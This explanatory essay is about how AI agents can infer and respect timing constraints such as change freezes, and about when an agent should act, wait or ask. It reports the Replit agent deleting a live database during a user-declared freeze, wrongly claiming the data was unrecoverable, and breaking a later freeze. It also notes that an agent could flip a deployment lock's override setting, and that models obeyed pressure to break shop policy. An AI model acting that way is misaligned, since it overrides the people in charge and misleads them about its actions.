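Constraint inference tries to find rules directly from what people avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead proposes a method that takes the goals as known and looks for constraints that explain why the person didn't pursue them in the most obvious way.

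*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises the procedure. The agent has a set of demonstrations and a model of the situation without the unknown constraints. It assumes that people choose better courses of action more often, though not always the best one. In simplified notation, the probability of a course of action τ under a set of constraints C is:

p(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

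R(τ) is the total reward of a course of action τ, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every τ that C allows. Adding a constraint removes some of these, so Z gets smaller and everything still allowed becomes more probable. The best constraint to add is therefore one that rules out a lot of behaviour that is probable under the model but absent from the demonstrations. The method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations.

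For the quarter-end rule, suppose that without a ban, each change to the accounting systems is equally likely to fall in any of the quarter's 13 weeks. The agent has seen 12 changes, none in the last week. A ban on the last week would leave 12 possible weeks, making each observed change 13/12 times as probable and all 12 together about 2.6 times as probable. But with only 12 changes, about four of the other weeks would also be empty on average, and a ban on any one of them would raise the probability just as much. With 100 changes, none in the last week, the factor would be about 3,000, and every other week would almost certainly contain at least one.

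The result also depends on what the agent thinks people want. If teams usually rush to finish their work before the quarter ends, the agent might expect half of all changes in the last week. If none of the 12 demonstrations falls in that week, they are 2¹², or 4,096, times as probable under a rule against changes that week as they are without one. If the agent assumes that nobody would want to make a change then, the absence is not evidence of a rule.

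Scobee and Sastry's method picks constraints from a set of candidates, so it can infer a ban on the last week only if that ban is a candidate and the state includes the week of the quarter. Somebody also has to decide how finely to divide time. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) makes a similar choice for a pendulum, approximating its continuous motion with a table of separate states. If the agent divides the quarter into months, it can't distinguish the silent last week from the three busy weeks before it.

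People may also avoid a time that no rule forbids. An engineer who never deploys on a Friday may simply dislike the risk of a ruined weekend. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to situations involving chance and estimate people's tolerance for risk along with the constraints. The distinction matters if the agent can make the same change more safely than the engineer, because a rule against Friday deployments would still apply to the agent.

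### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If q means that it is the last week of the quarter and d means that somebody deploys, the rule is:

G(q → ¬d)

G stands for "always", so the formula means that nobody ever deploys in the last week of a quarter. A person can easily check a formula like this, and a program can test any planned action against it.

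*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why learning such formulas from examples is hard: there are infinitely many possible rules, the learner doesn't know beforehand how much of the past a rule depends on, and no gradient shows how to adjust a wrong guess. The paper's method guesses which sequences the rule would accept or reject, choosing guesses that would make the demonstrations more likely. It then looks for rules that fit those guesses, and repeats the two steps. For tasks that a simple machine with a fixed number of states can describe, the method identified the task from only one or two expert demonstrations.

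That is far fewer than the 100 changes above, but a demonstration usually shows the person pursuing the thing to be learned, as when someone fetches a cup because they want it. A deployment on an ordinary Tuesday gives no evidence about how the team treats the last week of the quarter.

Calendars are hard to infer because of the amount of memory they require. If the learner's vocabulary includes q, it needs only the short formula above. Otherwise, it would have to count the days since the last quarter began, and quarters have between 90 and 92 days. A learner biased toward short formulas would then probably infer a simpler, incorrect rule, such as a ban on deploying after several days of silence.

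Logs also contain mistakes. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) groups each recorded sequence with others that differ from it in only a few entries and could be what really happened. The learned formula has to fit at least one sequence in every group. Suppose the log shows a deployment on only one of the last week's five days, Thursday, and that entry is an error. A record with no deployments differs from the log by one entry, so G(q → ¬d) can still fit. But if the deployment was real, the same tolerance could hide it, and the agent could miss that the company sometimes makes exceptions.

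Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that demonstrations often leave out safety requirements. In their method, a robot learns the basic movement from a demonstration, and an expert adds the missing requirements as formulas. An office agent could similarly learn from the log how to deploy and get the quarter-end rule from a person. This seems much more reliable than either of the learning methods, but somebody has to remember that the rule exists.

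### Traces of past restraint

An agent may have no log or demonstrations to learn from, but *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) showed that the current state of its environment can be informative too. In the paper's main example, a robot enters a room where a person has already been moving about, and an unbroken vase stands on the shortest route to the door. If the person hadn't cared about the vase, they would probably have broken it by now, so the robot concludes that it should walk around the vase too.

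To calculate this, the robot considers different possible preferences θ and asks how likely each makes the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₜ) · Π π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) · T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The sum covers every t-step history that could have led to s₀. For each history, the robot multiplies together the probability of its first state, the probability π_θ that a person with those preferences would have chosen each action, and the probability T that each action had the result it did. The robot needs a good model of the environment and a rough idea of how long people have been active there.

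In an office, a queue of unfinished work can take the place of the vase. Suppose the agent finds ten approved updates waiting, although the team normally deploys an update within a day of approving it. The queue helps the agent interpret the silent week, because each of the three explanations would produce a different queue. If only the logging had failed, the updates would already be in use and the queue would be short. If the team were away, nobody would have approved ten new updates. A freeze would explain why the updates were approved but not deployed.

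An agent that sees a queue on only one day can't tell whether the rule is "not in the last week of the quarter" or "not now". It would need to look on several dates or find dated records. Files usually carry the date of their last change, and if none of 200 configuration files has a date in the last week of any quarter, that is decent evidence for the rule. But each new change overwrites the previous date, so the agent would miss a quarter-end change to any file that was changed again later.

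Shah and Krasheninnikov also demonstrated a case where their method fails. When the vase stood far from the person's route but on the robot's, the robot could learn nothing from finding it intact, because the person would never have knocked it over anyway. An agent inferring a calendar has the same problem with actions that only agents take. If staff have never moved a whole ledger at 3 a.m. on the last night of the quarter, the reason may simply be that they were asleep.

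### Rare dates, exceptions and reasons

Many important dates come only once a year, and few logs go back far. If a team deploys once a week, the agent must see six quarter-ends without a deployment, which takes a year and a half, to raise its probability of a rule against deploying at quarter-end from 5 percent to 96 percent. Inferring a yearly freeze with the same confidence takes six years, and the company will probably have changed its systems by then.

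Searching for patterns makes false inferences more likely. Suppose the agent has three years of records for this team and looks for any calendar week in which nobody deployed in all three years. Each week has a 5 percent chance of meeting that test by luck alone, so the agent should expect to find two or three false freezes among 52 weeks. The problem goes away if the team normally deploys ten times a week, because a week with no deployments is then hard to explain by luck. Even then, one silent week in December doesn't show whether the team will also stop deploying next December.

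An agent that has inferred a freeze also may not know the reason for it, which determines when the freeze ends and what it covers. A freeze for an audit ends when the auditors finish, perhaps midweek. If the company is instead protecting its checkout page during the holiday sales, the freeze may never have covered changes to the internal phone directory. The log could look the same in both cases if nobody needed to change the directory.

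Exceptions can make an agent miss a real rule. Suppose the team deploys one urgent security fix during the last week of September, after the head of finance approves it by phone. Under a strict rule against deploying that week, the fix would have a probability of zero, so a method that considers only strict rules would reject the rule.

A more forgiving model would expect an average of half a deployment in a frozen week and ten in a normal one. With the same 5 percent prior, the probability of a freeze is then:

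| Deployments in the last week | Probability of a freeze |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 8% |

This handles the security fix well but creates a new problem if agents learn from logs that include other agents' work. If one agent takes the fix as a sign that small changes are acceptable and makes two of its own, the next agent to read the log will conclude there is almost certainly no freeze. Designers can prevent this by marking agents' actions and excluding them from the evidence. Approvals are harder because the log doesn't record the phone call.

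### Calling hours and local time

An agent that knows a rule may still not know what time it is for the person affected. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission forbids sales calls to people's homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. local time at the recipient's location. It counts text messages as calls.

The sender usually has only a phone number, and Americans keep their mobile numbers when they move. A text sent at 9 a.m. to a New York number arrives at 6 a.m. if the owner now lives in Los Angeles. Even when people haven't moved, their area code can cover two time zones. Florida's 850 includes Tallahassee, which is on Eastern time, and Pensacola, which is an hour behind.

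Inferring the wrong time zone can be expensive. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, someone who receives more than one unlawful call or text within a year can claim up to $500 for each, and courts can triple the amount if the sender acted knowingly. Suppose an agent sends two early-morning offers to 10,000 customers and has the wrong time zone for 2 percent of them. The company could owe 200 · 2 · $500, or $200,000, for messages that would have been lawful a few hours later.

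Recipients have brought many class actions over automated marketing texts sent outside these hours. In March 2025 a trade group, the Ecommerce Innovation Alliance, asked the FCC to rule that people who had agreed in writing to receive texts couldn't claim damages over the hour they were sent. Few people who sign up for a shop's discounts expect texts at 6 a.m., though their consent suggests that they don't mind getting the messages.

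An agent can improve its guess with a delivery address or the hours when the customer usually replies. Using reply hours is the same problem as inferring a working calendar, but with only one worker and very little data. For example, a customer who answers between noon and 2 a.m. Eastern time could live in California or work nights in Boston.

Time zones can also distort the evidence an agent uses to infer a company's calendar. Many servers keep their logs in Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of New York in September. A deployment at 9 p.m. New York time on 30 September therefore appears in the log at 1 a.m. on 1 October. A breach of the quarter-end rule then looks like a change made on the first day it was allowed.

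### When the calendar itself changes

Nasdaq and other US exchanges began longer trading hours on schedule on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street was up all night...* (2026). They now close for an hour at 8 p.m. for maintenance, and still close at weekends and on holidays.

The change shows how badly inference from behaviour can fail. Until that Sunday, an agent could have studied years of Nasdaq's records without finding a single trade at 10 p.m., and each further year would have made it more certain that the exchange was closed at that hour. People did want to trade then. Associated Press reports that brokerages and banks already handled overnight trades, which made up 0.8 percent of all trading between April and June 2026, up from 0.1 percent in 2021. An agent using constraint inference would have treated overnight trades elsewhere and none on Nasdaq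 as strong evidence of a rule against overnight trading on Nasdaq, and it would have been right until the rule ended.

Euronews' *Nasdaq confirms 23-hour trading from December with overnight session* (2026) appeared on 18 August, so an agent that read the news would have had more than three months' notice of the change. It would also have learned from coverage such as Marketplace's *Why are exchanges moving to 23-hour-a-day trading?* (2026) not to rely on daytime records of how far an order moves the price.

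Company reporting dates may change too, but less predictably. The SEC has proposed letting public companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Almazora (2026) reported in July, in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, that industry bodies including the CFA Institute objected that investors would know less and advisers' costs would rise. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the proposal, said in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the proposal had drawn more than 200,000 public comments, with 99 percent opposed. According to the campaign's August update, the SEC was trying to go ahead anyway. The change was still a proposal then, and quarterly reporting, which began 56 years ago, was still the rule.

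*Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) describes the proposal as giving companies a choice of how often to report, so an agent might no longer have one calendar to learn. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns of a less standardised market, in which an agent could learn little about one company's dates from its competitors'. Staff trading windows would move as well. Many companies forbid staff to trade the company's shares from around the end of a quarter until the results come out, and a company that dropped two of its four reports would have to decide how to restrict trading around the quarters without one.

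An agent that learns from behaviour has to let old evidence fade, or it will keep treating Nasdaq as closed at 10 p.m. for years after its hours change. But fading also erases yearly dates. If an observation's weight halves every 90 days, last December's freeze has only 6 percent of its original weight by this December. With slower fading, the agent remembers the freeze but takes longer to notice new trading hours. It can avoid this trade-off if someone has published a dated notice of the change, because the notice gives the date when the old records stop applying.

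## Freezes, waiting and asking: how to avoid acting at the wrong time

An agent with a calendar still has to decide what to do at a given moment, unless its company has already decided by declaring a freeze. It can act, wait or ask somebody, and the best choice depends on how much trouble a mistake, a delay and a question would each cause.

### How a company freezes its systems

GitLab makes software that other companies use to store and release code, and it runs a large online service of its own. GitLab's *Change Management*, a page of its staff handbook, describes two strengths of freeze, which the company calls production change locks:

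| Activity | Soft lock | Hard lock |
|---|---|---|
| high-risk changes to servers and databases | blocked | blocked |
| low-risk changes to servers and databases | allowed | blocked |
| new code for a small part of the service | allowed | blocked |
| new code for the whole service | allowed if the engineer on call is involved and no database change follows | blocked |
| repairs during a serious incident | allowed with approval | allowed with approval |

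GitLab's soft locks cover every weekend and the day of the monthly release. Its hard locks cover the long Thanksgiving weekend and the period from 20 December to 5 January. GitLab declares a hard lock only when few staff are available or its systems are seriously unstable. In April 2023, for example, it declared one for five days so that engineers could investigate and correct problems, according to GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2023).

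The Production Engineering team creates each lock, and managers from the team that releases new code approve the dates. An employee who wants an exception has to justify it in writing, estimate the effect on revenue and get approval from a vice president. This process would take too long during a serious incident, so the engineer on call can make a repair once the incident manager on call agrees.

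A deployment tool can enforce a change lock. GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, the documentation for a tool named Runway, describes a check that fails during a lock and halts the deployment. A service's owner can override the check by changing a setting, but the documentation adds that being able to do so doesn't count as an exemption. The check therefore stops people who have forgotten the lock, but not people who decide to ignore it. An agent investigating why its deployment failed could easily find the setting and change it, so the agent should work from an account that can't change it.

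Enforcement also depends on correct dates. GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025), the record of a year-end freeze, gives the last day as 5 January 2026 in its title but 5 December 2026 in its end-date field. A person would recognise the mistake at once, but an agent that read only the field would have refused to change anything for another eleven months.

For days without a lock, the handbook lists questions to consider when choosing a time. It recommends avoiding on-call shift changes and starting early in the working day, so that problems appear while the person who made the change is still there. It also suggests making risky changes when few customers are using the service. That can conflict with starting early in the working day, because a service with mostly local customers is quietest at night. An agent can watch a system at any hour, but it may need somebody's permission to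 reverse a change.

### Fridays and the small hours

Many programmers avoid releasing code on a Friday. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, looked for evidence in the history of two large projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla. They started from repairs that programmers had linked to a bug report, found the lines of code each repair altered, and looked up the earlier change that had last touched those lines. If that change came before the bug report, they generally counted it as faulty. The table shows the percentage of changes to files that turned out to be faulty:

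| Day | Eclipse | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11.3 | 39.1 |
| Tuesday | 10.4 | 44.1 |
| Wednesday | 11.1 | 41.2 |
| Thursday | 12.1 | 40.8 |
| Friday | 12.2 | 46.2 |
| Saturday | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Sunday | 11.6 | 26.4 |
| Average | 11.4 | 41.5 |

Friday was the worst day in both projects, but its rate of faulty changes was only 7 percent above the average in Eclipse and 11 percent above it in Mozilla. Thursday was almost as bad in Eclipse. The size of a change mattered far more than the day. Faulty changes in Eclipse touched 7.5 files on average, compared with 2.6 for the others.

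Part of the Friday effect comes from the kind of work people do on Fridays. In Eclipse, 23.7 percent of bug fixes were themselves faulty, compared with 8.1 percent of other changes, and fixes made up 24.0 percent of the work on Fridays but 20.8 percent overall. We can work out what Friday's rate would have been with the usual share of fixes:

0.208 · 23.2 + 0.792 · 8.7 ≈ 11.7 percent

Here 23.2 and 8.7 are Friday's own rates for fixes and for other changes. More than half of the gap between Friday and the average disappears. Mozilla's developers, by contrast, made no more fixes than usual on Fridays, but 55.6 percent of those fixes were faulty, compared with 45.2 percent of fixes over the whole week. Their other changes were faulty slightly less often than average. If Fridays made programmers careless in general, we would expect the two projects to show more similar patterns.

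Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011), in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, applied a similar method to 222,332 commits (recorded changes) in the Linux kernel and 31,098 in the PostgreSQL database. They found only small differences between days of the week, and the pattern differed between the two projects. The hour of the commit mattered more. About a quarter of all commits were buggy, but the rate was significantly higher between midnight and 4 a.m. and lower between 7 a.m. and noon. Their later *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics* added a third project, Xorg, and also found more bugs in commits from the small hours.

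Eyolfson and colleagues counted code as "buggy" if somebody later changed it in a commit containing the word "fix", even if the code had been correct when it was written. In a check of 200 commits per project, this method identified fixes with 86 to 87 percent precision and missed more than a quarter of them.

None of this shows that the hour causes the bugs. A programmer who commits code at 2 a.m. may be tired, but may also be dealing with an emergency or finishing something difficult that would have gone wrong at any hour. The time of a commit also marks only the end of the work, and in PostgreSQL the person who commits a change is usually not its author. Linux developers who kept office hours wrote more bugs than others, so their presence probably doesn't explain why morning commits were cleaner. A better test would compare similar changes by the same person at different hours, or assign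 the hours at random.

If programmers make mistakes at night because they are tired, an AI agent's code should be no worse at 2 a.m. than at 10 a.m., but a person reviewing it at 2 a.m. might still miss something.

These studies also measure how often a fault gets into the code, but most of the danger of bad timing comes from how long the fault does damage. Suppose a team repairs a fault within 2 hours on an ordinary day but takes 60 hours over a weekend. With Eclipse's rates, a change on an ordinary day causes 0.114 · 2, or about 0.23, expected hours of trouble. A change late on Friday causes 0.122 · 60, or about 7.3. That is 32 times as much, and almost all of the difference comes from the longer repair time rather than the higher fault rate on Fridays. The best reason to avoid Friday releases is therefore the one GitLab gives for its holiday locks, that fewer people are around to help.

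### What a freeze postpones

QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) describes a talk in which Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix argued against blanket freezes at a software conference on 16 November 2026. The talk was mainly about the habit of stopping all deployments after something breaks. During a freeze, bugs stay unfixed and security patches are delayed. Rollback windows, the periods in which engineers can still reverse an earlier change, may close. When the freeze ends, all the delayed changes go out at once.

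Releasing a backlog of changes all at once after a freeze makes faults more likely that day and harder to trace. Suppose a team releases 10 changes a day and 1 in 100 is faulty. The chance of at least one fault on a normal day is about 10 percent. After a freeze of ten working days, 100 changes are waiting, and if the team releases them all on the same morning, the chance of at least one fault is 63 percent. The freeze doesn't change the total number of faults, but the engineers now have 100 changes to examine instead of 10.

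In *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, a GitLab employee complained that a holiday lock would prevent deployments until 3 January and leave a "quite massive" number of changes waiting. GitLab's current handbook allows most new code during a soft lock.

Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with a system that estimates the risk of each deployment. It takes into account how important the service is, how much else would break if it failed, and how well the team has tested the change. Teams can then release low-risk changes even during a major incident or a busy launch. They try a change on a small part of the service first, or in one region at a time, and the system records whenever somebody bypasses a control.

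This seems right for a company with thousands of services that can change independently. But QCon's description gives no failure rates from before and after the switch, and the speakers accept that a freeze could make sense for a company whose software is one large program. The argument is also weaker for holiday freezes than for those that follow a failure, because the engineers needed to fix a change wrongly scored as safe may be on leave.

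Jain and Narayan spoke during a run of technology failures. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and two US government agencies within about a week. Several appeared to follow routine updates or security patches. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the latest outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

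A freeze in November would have only partly helped with Microsoft's outage, which interrupted email and other office tools around the world. The company blamed a server upgrade that failed partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer. Stopping upgrades would have delayed the failure, but the defect was already there.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, imposed a freeze after its own failure. On Friday 13 November, a contractor's new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the network with data. *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (Funk and Freking, 2026) reports that the system received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed the 25-year-old routers elsewhere. Communications and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres, and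 the government grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours.

The FAA then stopped installing the new routers and turned off those already in place. This freeze applies to one kind of equipment and has no set end date, because the FAA is still looking for the cause. ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported four days after the failure that the agency hadn't found the cause. In the meantime, air traffic control depends on the old routers that couldn't cope with the flood. The freeze may well be right, but it has the kind of downside that Jain and Narayan describe.

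Waiting to install security patches has become riskier. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than before, and companies are hurrying to repair them before attackers can use them. In the Wall Street Journal article *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan (2026) connects the outages with a flood of such patches. Neither news report gives the number of outages that began with a hurried patch. But a company that freezes its systems now has to weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of leaving a known flaw unrepaired, and the better choice can differ between two patches on the same day.

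### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit's AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* (2025) dates the event to 18 July.

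The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried the rollback function anyway and found on 19 July that it worked. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when a query came back empty. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

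On 20 July, Lemkin tried again to have the agent stop changing the code. It broke the new freeze within seconds, and he concluded that users of such services had no way to enforce one.

The first incident happened during a freeze, but its timing harm was close to zero. Timing harm is only the part of a loss that the same action at another time would have avoided, and deleting a live database without permission would have done about the same damage on any other day. The freeze made this destructive mistake a breach as well, because Lemkin had expressly forbidden it. On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again. The Register mentions no damage from that change, so it may have been a breach without harm.

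Replit's response dealt with both problems. According to Fortune, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects live data whether or not a freeze is in effect. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss code but not change it. A user who wants a freeze could switch to that mode instead of relying on the model to interpret an instruction correctly.

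### Checking each action outside the model

A company can apply the same idea to all of an agent's tools by having a separate program check each action before it runs. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built such a program, called Agent-C, and tested it with customer-service agents. One of the rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify a customer before opening an order. In simplified form, the rule is:

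before(open_order(order), True, find_user(email), owner(order) == output(find_user))

The rule restricts the action open_order, and "True" means it always applies. The agent must already have called find_user, and the last part requires the user it found to own the order. Other rules can require one action to follow another, or limit every use of a tool.

Agent-C keeps a record of everything the agent has done in the session. When the model proposes an action, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether any set of values can make a formula true, to check whether the session could still continue in some way that obeys the rules. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the action before it runs and has the model generate another. Checking for a possible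 continuation allows for rules that can be satisfied later. For example, an agent that must close every file it opens hasn't broken the rule just because a file is still open.

Kamath and colleagues used 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. The table gives the results without and with Agent-C:

| Model | Tasks | Runs that kept the rules | Runs that also completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
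| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | shop | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

The 100 percent follows from the design, since Agent-C allows only actions that the rules permit. More interestingly, the agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it. Some of that gain is automatic, because a run that broke a rule couldn't count as completed. In another 17 tasks, a simulated customer pressed the shop's agent to do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29 percent of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks made Qwen3-32B about 44 percent slower on ordinary tasks. These models all date from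 2025, and newer ones probably break fewer rules on their own.

"Temporal" in the paper's title refers to the order of steps. Agent-C numbers the actions in a session but doesn't record the date, so it can require a backup before a migration but can't by itself tell Tuesday from Friday. Its rules can, however, look up facts outside the session, as the example does with the owner of an order. A developer could supply a function that reads the company's list of freezes and then write:

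before(deploy(service), True, read_calendar(service), freeze_active(service) == false)

The agent would have to read the calendar before deploying anything, and Agent-C would block the deployment during a freeze even if the model had misread the dates. Kamath and colleagues didn't test a freeze rule. The closest rule they tested is the 24-hour cancellation rule in τ-bench, the benchmark that supplied their airline tasks. In one task, a customer insists on cancelling a ticket after the 24 hours have passed, and Agent-C prevented the cancellation with every model. But τ-bench's clock is fixed, so the test doesn't show what happens when a window opens or closes while the agent is working.

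Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the facts it looks up, but other people control a freeze calendar and may declare a freeze just after the agent checks it. The gap between the check and the action is a second or two for a deployment that starts at once, but a whole day for a job scheduled for the following night. A scheduled job should therefore check the calendar again when it starts.

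Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from a policy in plain English. A small model, Qwen3-8B, did as well with these rules as with the hand-written ones. A company could probably turn its freeze policy into rules the same way, but the program would enforce a wrong date as strictly as a correct one. It also can't enforce a window that nobody has recorded. For example, no rule forbade the restart that interrupted the payroll.

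### Whether to act, wait or ask

Suppose an agent wants to restart the payroll server, no freeze is in force, and the agent isn't sure whether payroll is running. A restart at a bad moment costs $50,000, a day's delay costs $200, and a question costs $20 of somebody's time. Let p be the chance that this is a bad moment. If the restart is certain to be safe tomorrow, and the person answers at once and correctly, the expected costs are:

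act: 50,000p

wait: 200

ask: 20 + 200p

Asking always costs $20, and it costs another $200 if the answer is that the agent has to wait. The table gives the results for four values of p, with the cheapest choice in the last column:

| Chance of a bad moment | Act | Wait | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $10 | $200 | $20.04 | act |
| 0.1% | $50 | $200 | $20.20 | ask |
| 1% | $500 | $200 | $22 | ask |
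| 95% | $47,500 | $200 | $210 | wait |

If the agent has nobody to ask, it should wait whenever 50,000p is more than 200, or p is above 0.4 percent. If it can ask, it should act when p is below about 0.04 percent, wait when p is above 90 percent, and ask when p is in between. That range is so wide that the agent rarely needs a precise estimate. For example, if it infers from a quiet deployment log that the probability of a freeze is between 5 and 70 percent, it should ask.

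The 0.4 percent threshold depends on tomorrow being safe. An agent that knows nothing about payday has no reason to think tomorrow is safer than today, so waiting costs 200 + 50,000p, which is $200 more than acting now. Waiting makes sense only if the agent knows something about the calendar, for example that payroll always finishes by Friday night. A longer risky period also makes waiting more expensive. If the agent suspects a ten-day audit, waiting it out costs $2,000, and the threshold for waiting without asking rises to 4 percent.

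People also give wrong answers. Suppose the person fails to notice a bad moment in a share e of cases and tells the agent to go ahead. The cost of asking becomes:

20 + 200p(1 − e) + 50,000pe

With p at 5 percent and e at 10 percent, this comes to $279, so waiting is cheaper. With p at 0.1 percent, asking is better than acting unless the person misses more than about 60 percent of the bad moments. Somebody who gets a hundred such questions a day, nearly all about harmless restarts, may soon approve them without looking and miss more than that. The company would then pay $2,000 a day for very little protection.

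The agent can ask fewer questions by asking about the calendar instead of a single action. The answer to "May I restart the server now?" covers one restart, while the answer to "On which days does payroll run, and when does it finish?" might cover the next fifty. If it does, the cost of asking falls from $20 to 40 cents per restart, and asking is worthwhile even when the chance of restarting at a bad time is about 1 in 125,000. The agent would have to store the answer and notice when payroll moves to another day.

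Sometimes the agent can also act on a small scale first. If it tries a software update on 1 percent of users, a fault might cost $500 instead of $50,000, and the trial is cheaper than asking as long as p is below about 6.7 percent. This works for faults that show up quickly and affect each user separately. It doesn't help with a tax deadline or with the payroll server, which can't be partly restarted.

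### Deadlines and emergencies

Suppose the restart also installs a new security certificate, the old one expires at midnight, and the company loses $40,000 if customers can't connect the next morning. Waiting a day now costs $40,000 instead of $200, so if the agent doesn't ask, it should wait only if p is above 80 percent.

The case for asking also becomes weaker. With p at 0.1 percent, acting costs $50 and asking costs 20 + 40,000 · 0.001, or $60. If the moment is bad, a correct answer saves the company only $10,000, the difference between the cost of missing the deadline and the cost of spoiling the payroll. At a chance of one in a thousand, that saving is worth $10, less than the $20 the question costs. Asking pays only when p is above 0.2 percent. If missing the deadline cost more than $50,000, the agent would restart the server whatever the answer was. A question could then help only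 if the person knew of another option, such as moving the payroll run.

The agent can avoid most of this difficulty by looking ahead, because a certificate's expiry date is known months in advance. If it asks on Monday about a certificate that expires on Friday, waiting a day still costs $200, so asking is again the cheapest choice when p is 0.1 percent.

In an emergency, every minute of delay costs money, including the minutes spent waiting for a reply. Say that a company's online shop is down and loses $1,000 a minute. Restarting a shared database would bring it back immediately but would also cause $50,000 of damage if payroll is running, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is. Any payroll run would finish within 20 minutes. The expected costs are:

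| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| restart now | $5,000 |
| wait 20 minutes without asking | $20,000 |
| ask someone who replies in 2 minutes | $3,820 |
| ask someone who replies in 15 minutes | $15,520 |

The company can therefore change what the agent should do by having somebody available. GitLab's rule for serious incidents works well because the engineer and the incident manager who must approve a repair are already on call. GitLab also requires patches that bypass the usual release process to link to an open incident, which makes it harder to use the emergency route for ordinary work.

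During a declared freeze, an agent should not act alone, even if it estimates that acting would do less harm than waiting. Other people have planned around the freeze, and the agent's estimate probably leaves out what they would lose. It can still wait or ask for an exception. Suppose a security patch is ready on the first day of a fifteen-day freeze, an attacker has a 1 percent chance of using the flaw each day, and an attack would cost $500,000. Leaving the flaw open for the whole freeze has an expected cost of about $70,000. If the patch has a 2 percent chance of causing $50,000 of damage, installing it has an expected cost of $1,000. The agent should ask for an exception that day and include both expected costs in the request. If the person in charge refuses, the agent should wait until the freeze ends to install the patch, and ask again if it learns that attackers have started using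 the flaw.
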